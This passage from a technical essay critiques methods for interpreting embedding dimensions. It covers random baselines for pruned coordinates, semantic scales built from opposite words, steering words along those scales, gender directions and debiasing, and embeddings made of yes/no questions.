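This gives 0.19 for birds and vegetables, which each kept about 19% of the coordinates, and 0.42 for furniture and vehicles, the largest sets. We would therefore expect low overlap even if the algorithm had chosen coordinates at random.

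The researchers also counted how many categories kept each coordinate. These counts can be compared with the averages for eight random sets of the same sizes as those in the results table.

| Number of categories that kept a coordinate | Reported | Expected from random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 220 | 237 |
| 4 or 5 | 74 | 59 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 or 8 | 0 | fewer than 1 |

If anything, the real sets overlap slightly more than random ones. The comparison is approximate because these sizes are averages from the held-out tests. When the researchers pruned with all the words, five of the categories kept only about 60 coordinates. Random sets of those sizes would overlap even less, and about 260 coordinates would appear in three sets or fewer.

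The same calculation applies to Bao and Hasson's comparison of verbs of seeing with verbs of knowing, such as "learn" and "discover". They found a coefficient of 0.42 for sighted people and 0.04 for blind people. They call the first a strong overlap and take it to mean that sighted people associate knowing with vision. Before comparing two sets, they cut the larger one to the size of the smaller, which left 126 coordinates in each set for sighted people and 25 for blind people. Random sets of those sizes would have average coefficients of 0.42 and 0.08, so most of the difference between the groups comes from how many coordinates the algorithm kept.

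Chance doesn't explain all of the study's results. For verbs such as "twinkle" and "glow", the sets for blind and sighted people had a coefficient of 0.89, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Many other pairs had coefficients between 0 and 0.05, which is below chance and may reflect real differences. But a coefficient can only be called high or low relative to its own baseline.

### Comparing with random coordinates

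A baseline is just as important for judging the quality of a pruned set. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) kept only the first 25% of the dimensions in embeddings from recent models, some of which had as many as 4,096. Performance hardly fell on a range of tasks, and choosing the dimensions at random instead made no important difference. In classification, two of the models did almost as well with eight dimensions as with thousands.

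Removing dimensions affected similarity judgements more than classification, but the effect can be small even when most dimensions are removed. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) report that gte-Qwen2 matched human ratings of sentence similarity almost as well with 256 of its 3,584 dimensions as with all of them. They also cite a 2025 study by Takeshita and others, in which randomly removing up to half of the dimensions worsened search and classification only slightly.

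In an embedding like this, almost any set of coordinates the size of the pruned set would perform as well as the whole, so the pruned set's performance is very little evidence that its coordinates are special. Two sets with no coordinates in common might also give nearly the same scores, so different coordinates needn't mean different semantics. A pruned set has to outperform random sets of the same size before it is worth interpreting its coordinates.

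Bao and Hasson included this control. The table gives some of their results for sighted people.

| Verbs | All 300 | Pruned | Random set of the same size | Pruned, tested on its own training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Sight | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Knowing | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Mechanical sounds | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

The chosen coordinates are clearly better than random ones for touch, but no better for mechanical sounds. For verbs of knowing, pruning doesn't improve on the full embedding, but the chosen coordinates do beat a random set, so they probably contain a disproportionate amount of the relevant information.

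The 2023 study did not test random sets of coordinates as a control. Its main result doesn't depend on that control, because its pruned sets beat the full embedding on held-out words, whereas random sets usually did worse than the full embedding in Bao and Hasson's tests. The control would matter more in the naming and probing steps. If 60 random coordinates predicted taste as well as the 60 chosen for vegetables, we would learn nothing about vegetables from the probe.

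Even a set that passes this test depends on the axes GloVe happened to produce, because rotating the vectors would give the algorithm 300 different coordinates to choose from. A simple way to check whether the result is arbitrary would be to rotate the vectors, prune again and see whether the first component gets the same name.

### Changing weights instead of deleting coordinates

Pruning grew out of an older method, reweighting, which Peterson and others introduced for images in 2017 and Richie and Bhatia applied to words. It keeps every coordinate but gives each one a weight, so that the similarity between words u and v becomes

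w₁u₁v₁ + w₂u₂v₂ + … + w₃₀₀u₃₀₀v₃₀₀

A regression finds the weights on embedding dimensions that best predict people's similarity ratings. When similarity is a plain dot product, pruning dimensions is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

In the vehicle example, if "driven" has a weight of w and the other coordinates have a weight of 1, the motorcycle scores 36w − 12 with the car and 12 − 36w with the bicycle. The model therefore agrees with people whenever w is below one third. Pruning sets w to 0, which implies that driving is irrelevant to people's judgements. Reweighting could set w to 0.2, which implies that driving matters less to people than to the model. Both weights fit the order of people's ratings equally well.

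Flechas Manrique and colleagues prefer pruning features to reweighting them. They argue that reweighting assumes the same features suit every category and only their emphasis needs to change, while pruning assumes that the right features for a category already have the right emphasis and only need separating from the rest. They also find the weights harder to interpret, because each applies to the product of two words' values rather than to a property of either word. Reweighting can also overfit, since twenty words make only 190 pairs, and 300 free weights could match the ratings perfectly, noise included, unless the regression penalises large weights.

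Both methods produce a model that differs from the original, so neither explains the original's judgements. A better fit also doesn't prove that people use the same features. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated brain recordings from a known set of features, then compared that set with a version in which they had replaced some of the features. Reweighting improved the fit to held-out data for both sets, and it didn't consistently make the correct set easier to identify.

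### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Another approach works out dimensions from human judgements alone, rather than starting from a model's coordinates as pruning and reweighting do. Researchers show people three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (*VICE*, 2022), and ask which is the odd one out. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that people may pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but pair the milk with wine when wine replaces the table.

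An algorithm then gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and adjusts the lists until they predict the choices. The probability that people pair objects i and j and reject k is

exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / (exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ))

where x is an object's list and exp is the exponential function. A penalty on the size of the numbers pushes most of them to zero. Suppose there are two dimensions, "food-related" and "drink-related", with tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine at (1, 1) and table at (0, 0). The probability of pairing tomato with milk is 0.58 when the third object is a table and 0.21 when it is wine.

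Most rotations of these lists would make some numbers negative or replace zeros with other values, so the axes are much less arbitrary than GloVe's. Each number can be read simply as the amount of some property.

In 2020, Martin Hebart and others used this method to find dimensions behind people's judgements of objects. Later work with 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects found 66 dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists their names, which include "animal-related", "red", "textile" and "valuable or precious". Some names, such as "wood-related or brown" and "tools or elongated", cover two properties that often go together, so a reader can't tell which one people respond to.

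These dimensions explain human choices, and using them to explain a model's choices would repeat the mistake made with pruned embeddings. But the method works on choices from any source, including a model.

### Dimensions from a model's own choices

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million questions to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using pictures. Both models are now several generations old. The researchers learned 66 dimensions from each model's answers and tested them on choices they had held back. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and the highest achievable accuracy depends on how consistent the answers to repeated questions are.

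| Source of the choices | Choices predicted | Ceiling | Dimensions that were easy to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 60 of 66 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% | 57 of 66 |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 62 of 66 |

The dimensions do quite well on several of the six conditions. Most reappeared when Du and colleagues repeated the procedure from 20 random starts, and 37 of GPT-3.5's had an average correlation above 0.9 with their closest matches. Explanations can also be short, since keeping only the three to eight strongest dimensions for each object gave 95% to 99% of the full set's predictive performance for GPT-3.5. The dimensions' names are less well supported, because the researchers chose them after looking at the top objects.

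Only 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions correlated above 0.4 with any human dimension. The model had no dimensions for colours such as red and black, but it had separate ones for frozen treats and hot drinks. In one set of three objects, people chose by colour while GPT-3.5 relied on a dimension called "protective", so using the human dimensions to explain the model's answer would give the wrong reason for it.

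Du and colleagues fitted their dimensions to the model's stated answers, which may not match its embeddings. To compare the two, they calculated similarities among 48 objects for two open models, once from each model's choices and once from the cosines between its internal vectors. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's choices correlated more strongly with people's choices (0.70) than with its own cosines. This may be partly because its vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, before the language part that gives the answer. Even so, dimensions learned from Qwen2-VL's answers would be a poor guide to the similarities between those vectors.

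The method can also be fitted to cosines or dot products instead of human judgements. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier. For each set of three images, they treated the two whose vectors had the largest dot product as the most similar pair. From 20 million such choices they learned 70 dimensions, which captured 84% of the variance in the similarities between images. The dimensions and the judgements both come from the classifier's vectors.

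They then compared these dimensions with those learned from people. Some looked alike and had similar names, but the resemblance was partly superficial. The network's "animal" dimension was high for some pictures of cages and mesh, and low for some animals included in the human dimension. To find out what decided each choice, the researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, with people relying more on meaning and the network more on appearance. Agreement with human choices therefore doesn't show that a model made them for human reasons, even when the dimensions share a name.

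This removal test nearly meets the causal condition, but it changes the 70-number summary rather than the network. Even when the summary predicts a choice correctly, the network could have reached it through some combination of features that the summary only approximates. The dimensions are closely tied to the network's vectors, since a linear formula using those vectors explained at least 75% of the variance in each dimension. Changing the colour, shape or background of a picture also mostly moved the dimensions in the direction their names suggested. Du and colleagues could not establish such a link to GPT-3.5's internal vectors because the model is closed. They suggest that prompts stressing a property such as "red" could bring models' choices closer to people's. Trying such prompts would at least test the dimensions' names against the model's behaviour.

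### What a match with people leaves out

Many of a model's dimensions resemble people's, but a study of 162 image models suggests that keeping only those would leave out a good deal. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split each model's similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions and measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other models. Raters then looked at the top 64 pictures for each of about a thousand dimensions and said whether the pictures had anything in common.

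The raters could find no theme in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with 4% of the most widely shared dimensions. Models with more of the shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better. But how widely a dimension was shared had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much it contributed to a model's own similarities.

Matching people's similarity ratings doesn't guarantee features that people can interpret. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where a feature would respond in a new image. A model's match to fine-grained human similarity judgements didn't predict how well people did at this task, but its match to broad semantic groupings was a better predictor.

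Both studies are about images, and word embeddings may behave differently. If they behave similarly, selecting dimensions that fit human similarity ratings will tend to favour those that are easy to name. The resulting explanation will look more complete than it is, because it will leave out dimensions that nobody can name but that the model's judgements depend on just as much.

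## Scales built from opposite words

Researchers can also choose a name first, then build an axis to fit it. To measure kindness, they subtract the vector for "cruel" from the vector for "kind" and see where other words fall along the resulting direction. Both ends of this scale are named from the start, whereas an independent component usually has a readable theme at only one end. But the name reflects only what the researchers meant to measure, so they still have to check that the scale measures it and that the model's judgements depend on it.

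### Making a scale

One pair of opposites is rarely enough. "Kind" also means "type", as in "what kind of car", so the difference between "kind" and "cruel" contains something besides kindness. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, therefore use ten pairs for each scale. They scale each pair's difference to length one and take the average:

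d = (1/N) Σⱼ (pⱼ − nⱼ) / |pⱼ − nⱼ|

Here pⱼ and nⱼ are the vectors of the positive and negative words in pair j, and N is the number of pairs. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and d.

Suppose a model has only two numbers per word. The first reflects kindness and the second reflects everything else.

| Positive word | Negative word | Difference | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
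| kind (5, 4) | cruel (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| gentle (5, 1) | harsh (1, 4) | (4, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Each difference includes something besides kindness, but these unrelated parts cancel in the average, (0.8, 0). If "nurse" is at (4, 3), it scores 0.8. If "winter" is at (−3, 4), it scores −0.6, which is towards the cruel end of the scale.

### Ordering animals by size and cities by cost

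A dolphin and an alligator are similar in size, less similar in intelligence, and very different in how dangerous they are. A single cosine similarity can't express all three comparisons, but a separate scale for each can. Grand, Blank and colleagues tested such scales on GloVe vectors in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022). They used three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny", and averaged the nine differences between vectors from opposite ends. They compared the order of words on each scale with ratings from 25 people.

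The study compared the scales with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or clothing by wealth. The median correlation was 0.47, and individual correlations ranged widely, with 0.94 for names by gender and −0.15 for cities by cost. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the low correlations, because the ratings were generally reliable and the low correlations didn't occur mainly where the ratings were less reliable.

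Both ends of a scale matter. When Grand and colleagues used only the words for one end, the median correlation fell to 0.06. The vector for "big" contains a lot of information unrelated to size, and subtracting the vector for "small" removes much of it.

The nine differences behind one scale don't point in quite the same direction. Grand, Blank and colleagues' *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average cosine of 0.533 between one difference and the average of the other eight. For differences from another scale, the figure was 0.095. Most of the agreement within a scale could come from reusing words, because each difference shares a word with four of the other eight. If the six words had unrelated vectors of equal length, the same calculation would give 0.43. Ten pairs with no words in common would provide a better test.

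The danger scale worked for every category the researchers tried it on, but the intelligence scale worked only for some. The method is also harder to apply to longer texts. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which applies it to people's own writing, points out that earlier studies mostly dealt with isolated words or well-defined categories, whose meanings are more stable.

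### Correcting weak scales with human ratings

A scale may order words badly because its opposite words were poorly chosen. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) use human ratings to correct such scales. They look for a direction f on which each rated word's position, w · f, matches a linear function of its rating. They penalise directions that differ from the original scale and add the opposite words to the training data with extreme ratings.

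The ratings are of little use without the opposite words. With 300 coordinates and around 40 training words, many directions fit the ratings exactly, and Erk and Apidianaki got a perfect fit even after shuffling the ratings among the words. Combining the ratings with the opposite words worked much better. With GloVe vectors, the share of word pairs in the same order as in the human ratings rose from 64% to 80%. The weakest fifth of the scales improved by 27.3 percentage points on average and the strongest fifth by 1.7.

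These figures probably overstate the improvement, because most of the pairs include a training word. With 50 words, 10 of them held out, 400 pairs contain one held-out word and one training word, and only 45 contain two held-out words. A method that ordered the training words perfectly and put every held-out word in the middle would get about 75% of the 400 right without using any information about the held-out words.

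Erk and Apidianaki also print full rankings of the held-out words for two examples. Counting only pairs of held-out words in those rankings gives a mixed result.

| Held-out words | Correct order, opposites only | Correct order, with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 13 animals by size | 63% | 82% |
| 21 items of clothing by wealth | 79% | 73% |

For animals, the ratings corrected some large errors, such as a scale that ranked ants as larger than seals, but for clothing they made the order slightly worse. These results show that the headline figures are a poor guide to how the method performs on new words. Each example uses only one split of the data, so they don't show that the method fails in general.

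Even a real improvement may not help explain the model. If the original opposites were badly chosen, the ratings can help find a direction for size that the embedding already contains. But if the embedding itself represents ants as large, a scale that places them correctly hides that fact. As with pruned embeddings, a better match to human ratings doesn't show which case applies.

### Rebuilding whole vectors from opposites

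A few scales cover only a small part of an embedding. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, instead use 1,468 pairs of opposites to replace the whole vector. They don't simply project each word onto each scale. They look for amounts x₁, x₂ and so on that rebuild the word's vector w from the differences s₁, s₂ and so on:

x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … = w

Suppose the difference for hot and cold is (2, 0) and the difference for hard and soft is (1, 1). A word at (3, 1) then gets a value of 1 on each scale, because (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1).

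With 1,468 scales and only 300 coordinates, infinitely many sets of scale values rebuild a word's vector exactly. POLAR uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Exact rebuilding means the scales have excellent coverage, but there is less reason to trust any particular value, because another set could fit equally well and describe the word differently.

Like whitening, POLAR changes the similarity scores, so its scales explain only the new scores. GloVe's correlation with SimLex-999 rose from 0.374 to 0.455, while word2vec's correlation with a set of relatedness ratings fell from 0.635 to 0.554. On most other tasks, performance stayed within a few percent of the original.

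Mathew and colleagues tested whether people agree with POLAR's choice of scales. For each of 100 words, they showed three annotators ten scales: the five with the largest values and five chosen at random from the half with the smallest values. Each annotator picked the five that best described the word. The researchers then ranked the scales by how many annotators chose them and checked whether the top choices were all among the five with the largest values.

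| Annotators' top choices | All among POLAR's five | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 50% |
| First two | 67% | 22% |
| First three | 42% | 8% |
| First four | 22% | 2% |
| All five | 9% | under 1% |

The overlap looks weak after the second choice partly because each row also requires all the earlier choices to match. When the first two choices were both among POLAR's five, the third was too in 63% of cases, compared with 38% by chance. For the fifth choice, given the first four, the figures were 39% and 17%. Agreement therefore declines but stays above chance. The annotators didn't agree well with one another either, sharing 2.4 of five scales on average.

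The test shows that people can tell POLAR's strongest scales from its weakest. This is evidence that the scales are plausible, but it is little evidence of how much their names explain. The top scale is run–stop for "run" and apple–orange for "apple". Both are circular, since a word naturally scores high on a scale it helped to define. Other scales are hard to interpret. The second scale for "phone" is fix–science, which few people would recognise as opposites.

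### Evaluation, potency and activity

Psychologists used scales of opposites long before word embeddings existed. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and others asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, a method they called the semantic differential. Ratings on dozens of scales depended largely on three underlying dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). The same three dimensions appeared in many countries.

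Kozlowski and colleagues looked for this structure in large language models. They used a survey of 1,750 people in the US, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept 301 words and 28 scales. They took the models' word vectors from the embedding matrices of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. An embedding matrix holds the vector a model assigns to each token before taking context into account, so it works much like a static embedding.

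Across the 28 scales, the words' positions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7. The model also reproduced the relationships between scales. If people who rate something as soft also tend to rate it as kind, the directions for soft–hard and kind–cruel are likely to be close together. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosines between pairs of scales correlated at 0.76 with the survey correlations between the same pairs.

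The researchers then applied principal component analysis to the words' 28 scores. The first three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variance. They would have accounted for about 11% if all 28 scales had been uncorrelated and had equal variance.

| Component | Words at either end in the survey | Interpretation in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fraud, thief / graceful, peace | Evaluation, with bad–good as the strongest scale |
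| 2 | lazy, soft / sword, army | "Vibrancy", from plain and slow to spicy and fiery |
| 3 | plain, chair, box / tornado, child, puppies | Roughly activity, from calm and slow to rapid and danger |

The second component is the main exception. In Gemma, its strongest scales are blank–colourful and bland–savoury. In the survey, they are passive–active and slow–fast, which suggest activity, but Kozlowski and colleagues think the component is closer to Osgood's potency because of words like "sword" and "army".

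The analysis covers only the scores on 28 scales, so it doesn't show that meaning in Gemma is roughly three-dimensional. The scales can span at most 28 dimensions of an embedding that has more than a thousand. Similarly, if people's height were measured in inches, centimetres and feet, one component would hold all the variance, but this wouldn't show that people differ only in height. Even within the 28 scores, three components leave 45% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

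Most of the original scales came from a 1958 study that tried to cover as much of semantic space as possible, and the researchers dropped several near-duplicates. But scales like these mainly measure a word's connotations. "Tornado", "child" and "puppies" all lie at the active end of the survey's third component, so their positions there can't explain why anyone would judge a child to be more like a puppy than a tornado.

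A follow-up study, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), found similar patterns deeper inside language models, where the vectors depend on context. It used 360 words and 32 scales with the 3-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The strongest correlations with human ratings were above 0.8 and the weakest above 0.3. Unlike the earlier study, it also analysed the scale directions without projecting any words onto them. Three components accounted for over 45% of the variance in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, so the overlap between scales isn't just an effect of which words the survey included.

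The first component again matched evaluation, but the second and third matched the human components less well. The three-dimensional spaces lined up closely once the researchers allowed the axes to rotate. This supports a claim about the space the scales share, but not separate claims that the model has a potency axis and an activity axis.

### Moving a word along a scale

To test whether a word's position in the embedding affects a model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma questions such as whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". They recorded the probability of each answer and averaged over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of the two words. They then moved the word's vector along one scale and asked about all the other scales. In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it kind.

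The side effect's size should depend on how closely the scales line up. Suppose a word's vector has length one and is at right angles to both scales, which have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. Kozlowski and colleagues moved each vector by 0.35 of its length and then restored its original length.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with beautiful–ugly | 0 | 0.33 |
| Cosine with kind–cruel | 0 | 0.10 |

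The models' stated answers also followed the geometry of the vectors. In all three models, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales. For the most closely aligned scales, the change averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The effects were weaker but still clear in the two larger models.

This is better causal evidence than there is for most named dimensions. When the researchers changed a word's position, the model's stated answer changed, and the angle between the scales predicted the size of the change. Pairs of scales at nearly right angles serve as a control, because a shift that merely confused the model would have changed the answers for those pairs too.

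As with the direction swaps in GPT-2, however, this doesn't explain the model's original answer. If Gemma is 80% likely to call winter cruel, the experiment doesn't show how much of that probability comes from the position of "winter" on the kind–cruel scale. The answer may depend more on facts about cold and hunger encoded in other directions. Removing the word's component along the scale and asking again would test this more directly.

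The effect may also be small in large models. Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the experiment in Llama's middle layers, changing only the vectors of the word being judged. The side effects again followed the cosines, but steering was about ten times weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion-parameter one, even on the scale they were steering along. They conclude that the larger model is harder to steer, not that its scales are more independent. Alternatively, the vectors of later words in the prompt may already carry the meaning of "winter" by the middle layers, so changing the vector of "winter" itself has little effect.

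### Whether to separate overlapping scales

If moving a word towards "beautiful" also moves it towards "kind", the label "beautiful" doesn't fully describe the change. One way to separate the scales is to subtract their overlap. If the directions b for beauty and k for kindness have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word along b − 0.3k changes its position on b but not on k. In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a more general method that whitens the space before building the scales, so that changing one concept affects the others as little as possible.

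There are good reasons to change a word's position on one scale without changing its position on others. If someone says that a model judged a word favourably because the word was beautiful, the effect should not depend on kindness changing at the same time. An experiment that changes both can't show which one mattered. Separating them also has practical value for anyone who steers a model's behaviour, since side effects can be harmful.

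Kozlowski and colleagues object that the overlap is part of the meaning. When they whitened Gemma's embeddings, the average correlation between the scales and human ratings fell by about 20%. People also tend to see beautiful things as good and kind, so a beauty scale without these associations no longer measures quite what people mean by beauty.

That result is a reason to keep the overlap when the aim is to model human associations. But it was measured against people's ratings, so it doesn't show which scales best explain the model. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well the overlapping and separated scales predict the model's own answers. Separated scales are also harder to name, since subtracting kindness from beauty leaves "beauty apart from kindness", and after subtracting 27 other scales, what remains may have no ordinary name.

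As with unstable features, a researcher can avoid this problem by reporting what the overlapping scales share. A claim that the model associates a word with good things may be better supported than a claim about beauty or kindness in particular, though it is less informative.

### The gender direction

Gender is the best-known scale in word embeddings and one of the easiest to validate. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) built it from ten word pairs, including she–he, woman–man and daughter–son, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The scale was the first principal component of the differences between the paired vectors, rather than their average. The occupations closest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", while those closest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The positions of occupations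 between "she" and "he" had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's judgements of which jobs are stereotypically female or male.

Even this scale has no reliable midpoint, so a word with a positive score isn't always feminine. The vector for "male", for example, lies on the female side, though not as far along as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this may come from phrases such as "male nurse", since writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected.

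They also used the gender direction g to measure how much gender contributes to the similarity between two words. They removed g from both vectors, rescaled them to length one and calculated what share of the original cosine had disappeared. For "receptionist" and "softball", which have little in common except their female associations, the share was 67%. This is close to what an explanation by named dimensions should provide, because it measures how much a named dimension contributes to a similarity score.

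To reduce the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted the part of each gender-neutral word's vector that lies along g and rescaled the rest to length one. They then made the words in each gendered pair equally distant from every neutral word, so that "nurse" was exactly as close to "he" as to "she".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much gender bias remains in word embeddings after debiasing. They took the 500 words with the strongest female bias and the 500 with the strongest male bias, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a program to sort these words into two groups from their debiased vectors alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

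| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Groups match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier predicts the original bias | 98.3% | 88.9% |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate. After they removed that coordinate, the groups still matched the original bias 85.6% of the time.

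Removing the gender direction g changes so little because, for most pairs of words, nearly all the similarity comes from other directions. This direction contributes (w · g)(v · g) to the cosine between words w and v. For 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with g, so the contribution for a typical pair is roughly 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. The contribution is larger for strongly biased words, and a pair such as "receptionist" and "softball" may share little else.

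Those other directions may not all count as gender. The words with the strongest female bias included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and those with the strongest male bias included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these by topic, with clothing and family in one group and sport in the other. Gonen and Goldberg reply, in effect, that discrimination would work this way in practice. A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer words typical of men's CVs without using the gender direction. They conclude that the direction can measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

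A valid scale can therefore leave much of a model's judgement unexplained. A word's position on the gender axis is a good sign of its gender associations, but it may explain very little of why the model places "nurse" near "receptionist". Someone who removed the axis and found the two words still close together might wrongly conclude that gender played no part in their placement.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes several later attempts to capture the gender information that one direction misses. One finds the boundary that best separates clearly female words from clearly male ones and uses the axis perpendicular to it. Another, iterative nullspace projection, is the repeated probing that also deleted unrelated information from BERT. Thorough removal can therefore make it harder to tell what gender itself contributed.

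Newer language models also have a usable gender direction. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found one in each of four models. They averaged each gendered word's vector over 6,000 contexts, then took the differences between paired words. The first principal component explained 32% to 42% of the variance in those differences. To test this direction, they trained simple classifiers to predict whether a first name belongs mostly to women or to men.

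| Model | Using the whole vector | Using only the gender axis | Using a random axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 75% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| OLMo 7B | 77% | 81% | 56% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 66% | 71% | 56% |

In three of the models, one number, the name's position on the gender axis, worked as well as the whole vector or better. The whole vector includes that axis, so it can do worse only because a classifier given thousands of numbers per name and about 330 training names fits a lot of noise. The result therefore doesn't mean that all the gender information lies on one axis.

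A name's position on the axis also depends on its context, shifting towards the female end when the name appears near "nurse" and towards the male end near "comedian". An and colleagues then tested whether these positions explain biased behaviour. They gave the models biographies with different first names and asked for the person's occupation. The models were better at identifying jobs held mostly by women when the name was feminine, and jobs held mostly by men when it was masculine. The names' positions on the gender axis correlated only to a limited extent with this bias, although they are a fairly good guide to whether a model treats a name as a woman's or a man's.

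## Embeddings designed to be readable, and whether readers can use them

Removing the gender scale from an embedding changes little because most of each similarity score comes from directions that nobody has named. One way to avoid unnamed directions is to build an embedding whose coordinates are all named from the start. In the most developed version, each coordinate is the answer to a yes/no question about the text, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

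### Yes/no questions as coordinates

Suppose there are three questions: whether an animal lives in water, whether it is a mammal and whether it uses echolocation. A dolphin is then (1, 1, 1), a bat is (0, 1, 1) and a shark is (1, 0, 0). If two animals have n₁ and n₂ yes answers, their cosine similarity is the number of yes answers they share, divided by √(n₁n₂).

| Pair | water | mammal | echolocation | Cosine |
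|---|---|---|---|---|
| dolphin, bat | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| dolphin, shark | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| bat, shark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can see that the dolphin scores higher with the bat than with the shark because it shares two yes answers with the bat and only one with the shark.

The hard part is finding questions that work for any text. In 2023, McInerney and others used questions written by experts to classify patients' clinical notes. In 2024, Benara and others had a language model write the questions, which they used to predict people's brain responses to language. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, wanted a set for general use and produced it in three steps:

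1. They sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters, using an ordinary embedding model called UAE-Large-V1.
2. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini six texts from inside it and 36 from outside, half of them from the three nearest clusters. They asked for ten questions with the answer "yes" for all the inside texts and "no" for all the others.
3. They tested each question on ten more texts, five from inside the cluster and five from outside. A question's quality is the share of yes answers inside minus the share outside. They kept the best four per cluster and dropped near-duplicates, which left 9,614 questions.

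The texts from neighbouring clusters are included to make the questions specific. In Sun and colleagues' toy example, the cluster contains whales and dolphins, and the other animals are sharks, rays, giraffes, deer, eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" gets a yes for both animals in the cluster and for two of the six outside it, so its quality is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. "Is it a mammal?" also scores 0.67, while a question about echolocation scores 1 because it gets a yes only for the animals in the cluster.

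Having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 of the questions for each of 8.8 million web passages would cost about $245,000. Sun and colleagues cut the cost to $41 by having it answer each question for only 1,000 texts, then training a small network for each question to predict the answer from a text's UAE-Large-V1 embedding.

### Hundreds of equal reasons

In Sun and colleagues' tests, the average pair of sentences shared 449 yes answers, compared with 1,467 when the questions were written in Benara's way, without the contrasting clusters. At ten words per question, a full explanation of how similar two sentences are would take about 4,500 words for a pair with 449 shared answers.

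A reader can't get around this by looking only at the most important questions. Every answer is 0 or 1, so each shared yes adds the same amount to the score, and any five out of 449 account for about 1% of it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a study of cocoa and a study of dark chocolate both get a yes for "Is the content related to personal health or well-being?" and for "Is the article intended for educational purposes?" The two answers count equally, so health can matter more than education only if the set contains more questions about health.

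Many of the "yes" answers are also doubtful. The small networks matched 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on new texts, but always answering "no" would have matched 88%. When the networks answered "yes", GPT-4o-mini agreed only 74% of the time. If mistakes on two texts were independent, GPT-4o-mini would agree with both answers for only about 55% of the questions the networks answered "yes" for both texts. The true figure is probably higher, because similar texts are likely to cause the same mistakes.

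### Replacing specific questions with general ones

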